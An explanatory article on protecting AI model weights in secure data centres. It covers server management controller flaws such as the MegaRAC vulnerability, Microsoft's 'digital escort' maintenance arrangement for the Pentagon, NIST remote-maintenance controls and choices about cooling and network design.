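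In December 2014 the US Government Accountability Office reported that nobody in the Department of Homeland Security was assessing or addressing the cyber risk to building and door controls in the nearly 9,000 federal sites guarded by the department's Federal Protective Service. This suggests that a building can go through years of security reviews without anybody taking responsibility for these systems. But the finding is old and mostly concerns ordinary government buildings, so it doesn't establish how well a modern data centre protects its cooling.

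### The computer inside the server

A server's management controller is more dangerous than a chiller because it is already attached to the machine a spy wants. NSA (2023), a notice about guidance the agency wrote with CISA, warns that an intruder who controls one can switch off security features, alter data on attached drives and spread malicious code through the network. Neal Ziring, technical director of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, said people frequently overlook these controllers' defences. Ordinary security software runs on the server's operating system, so it may not detect what the controller does beneath it.

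These controllers are also hard to maintain. SecurityWeek reports that many don't work with the software a company uses to manage staff accounts, so administrators have to send them updates and other commands over network connections. An air-gapped site can use an internal network for this, but it still needs a network, and that network reaches every server in the hall.

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's widely used management firmware. Firmware is the basic software built into hardware. The flaw let an attacker take full control of a server's management controller without a password. Eclypsium says the attacker could then restart servers endlessly or permanently damage them with excessive voltage, and that the attack might spread to thousands of machines in a data centre.

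On 25 June, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit (CISA, 2025). Eclypsium says it was the first flaw in a management controller to make the list. Federal civilian agencies had until 16 July to fix the flaw or stop using the product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*.

Eclypsium sells protection for this kind of hardware, so it has reason to emphasise the danger. CISA's listing is better evidence that somebody used the flaw, but CISA didn't name the attackers or victims in the notice, or report any theft of AI weights. Nvidia, a supplier with less to gain from the publicity, has provided some confirmation of the wider problem. Its own testers found serious flaws in server management firmware and confirmed that they could use them to disable Secure Boot, which stops a machine from starting with unauthorised software.

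Whether an intruder who controls the server can steal the weights depends mostly on the AI chips. If a chip keeps the host computer out of its memory, as the SL5 draft requires, an intruder in the management controller should find only encrypted data. He has a better chance of reading the weights on chips that rely partly on the host's processor for this protection. He also needs a way to get a terabyte of data out of the building. If the company has left the management network connected to the outside, he could send the file that way, and it might bypass all the guarded links.

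### Digital escorts

Cloud software often needs maintenance by specialists, many of whom work abroad. In July 2025, the American investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Pentagon computer systems. Renee Dudley, the reporter who uncovered the practice, recalls in ProPublica's *How Microsoft’s “Little Workaround” Created a Major Pentagon Threat* that she first thought the tip too far-fetched to be true.

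The Pentagon required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft worked around this rule by hiring "digital escorts", US-based workers with security clearances. An engineer abroad described a job, such as updating a firewall or reading logs to find a fault, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the government's system.

The foreign engineer decided what the escort typed without ever touching the system. "We’re trusting that what they’re doing isn’t malicious, but we really can’t tell," one escort told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said escorts would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. A project manager involved in hiring escorts through Lockheed Martin had warned Microsoft early on, around 2016, that people willing to accept the relatively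 low pay would not have the "right eyes" for the job.

Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who says he helped develop the idea, argued that safeguards such as audit logs left little risk. A log records what people do on a system, so it can help investigators find a malicious command later, but that may be too late if the weights file has been stolen. In the example of the forgotten maintenance connection, a company that reviews its logs once a month would discover the theft up to three weeks after the thief had finished.

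The escorts handled the government's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. Nobody appears to have shown publicly that a spy used the arrangement. But Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the NSA, said he and his old colleagues "would love to have had access like that".

Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, but a spokesperson for the Pentagon's own IT agency said, "Literally no one seems to know anything about this" (Burke, 2025, *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*). ProPublica found that a security plan Microsoft had submitted mentioned neither its operations in China nor foreign engineers. The officials responsible for the data therefore had little chance to judge whether the escorts were good enough.

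The rules changed quickly once the story was out.

- In July 2025 Microsoft said that engineering teams in China would no longer support the Pentagon's cloud, according to Windows Central. It also confirmed to ProPublica that it had used similar escorts in a cloud for other parts of the government.
- In August the Pentagon sent Microsoft a "letter of concern", ordered an outside audit and began to investigate whether the engineers had put anything in the code (ProPublica notes that such a letter is milder than the notice that can lead to the end of a contract).
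- In September the Pentagon banned cloud suppliers from using staff in China. Escorts now have to be technically qualified in the system concerned, and logs must identify both people, the country the engineer comes from and the commands they ran, ProPublica reports.
- In December President Trump signed a law that bars people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the Pentagon's cloud. It also requires regular briefings to Congress until 2029, according to ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*.

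Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had written that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain Pentagon systems. His department's rules are less strict. They ban engineers from particular countries but still allow those from friendly countries with a qualified escort. That is probably sensible, because requiring qualified escorts deals with more of the problem than banning particular countries does. An unqualified escort can't recognise a malicious command, whether the engineer sending it is abroad or in Ohio. But people who can judge every command are scarce, and a laboratory that finds them may prefer to have them do the maintenance.

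An air gap would prevent a live remote maintenance session, but employees could still mistakenly trust commands from outside. If a server fails and the manufacturer emails a list of commands, an employee can carry the list into the server hall and type it in. The air gap makes it hard for a malicious command to send the weights out, but it doesn't stop the command from damaging the server or weakening its defences for a later theft.

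### Maintaining a site that nobody can reach

NIST's security catalogue has a control for remote maintenance, called MA-4 or "nonlocal maintenance". It covers anybody who services a system over a network, whether from another country or an office down the corridor. The organisation has to approve and monitor the work, require strong proof of identity, keep records and close the connection afterwards. A stricter version requires the technician's computer to be as secure as the machine it services. If it isn't, staff have to disconnect the part being serviced and wipe it before the session, then inspect it before reconnecting it.

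These rules would have caught some of the problems with the digital escorts, but a supervisor who doesn't understand the commands can follow every rule and still approve a malicious command. The rules work best with separate networks. CISA and the NSA advise companies to put management controllers on their own virtual network, which shares cables and switches with other traffic and relies on software to keep the traffic separate. For weights that a hostile state wants, a physically separate network is safer, since a flaw in the switches could join two virtual networks.

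One-way links help protect building controls if they point in the right direction. If a link only carries readings out of the cooling plant, the supplier can see a pump failing but can't close a valve, so an intruder at the supplier can't use the link to overheat the hall. A one-way link from the servers to the building management system would be a mistake if it could carry more than a few readings, because it could also carry secrets out. The cooling system often doesn't need that link, because it can measure the temperature of its own returning water.

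Spare parts reduce the need for urgent deliveries, which a spy may find easier to intercept because he knows where the part is going. If one part fails every hour and a delivery comes every four weeks, the site uses

24 × 28 = 672 parts

between deliveries. That is expensive but gives staff time to inspect each part before they need it. Spare pumps and valves that staff can turn by hand would also let them keep the hall cool after an attack on the controls.

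Updates are harder to stockpile. Thiergart and colleagues require outside data, including code and configuration files, to stay in a physically separate staging area until it has passed screening. They also want companies that develop their own critical components to keep the source code and testing tools, so that the companies can maintain those components without a supplier. A laboratory could do the same for its management firmware, but it would then have to find and fix the flaws itself. If it relies on a supplier, a flaw like the one in MegaRAC may remain unpatched longer behind an air gap than outside it, although fewer attackers can reach it.

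The on-site staff will need more training than usual, because the draft bans wireless devices and video conferencing equipment from the secure areas. A technician who finds an unfamiliar fault can't show it to the manufacturer over video. She has to describe it from outside the room, or the manufacturer has to send somebody.

The March 2026 draft contains little else about maintenance. It covers ten of the 20 control families in NIST's catalogue, but not the maintenance family. The web edition by Thiergart and colleagues, updated on 4 June, still has 43 controls in ten families. They chose measures that take years to arrange and say that most controls from existing high-security standards will also be necessary, so the omission doesn't mean they consider maintenance unimportant.

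Rules about logins and records can wait for a later version, but before pouring the concrete, a company has to decide whether two secure halls will share a chiller, a power supply or a fire suppression system. Thiergart and colleagues list the isolation of such shared systems among their open questions. Designers can start from the supplement for industrial control systems, a class that includes building controls, issued by CNSS, the committee that sets security rules for US national security systems.

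A laboratory that already has a building should probably secure the server management network first. It is the only one of these systems that leads directly to the weights, and a company can disconnect it from outside networks without rebuilding anything. If the building is still being planned, the laboratory should start with the cooling, which is much harder to separate later.
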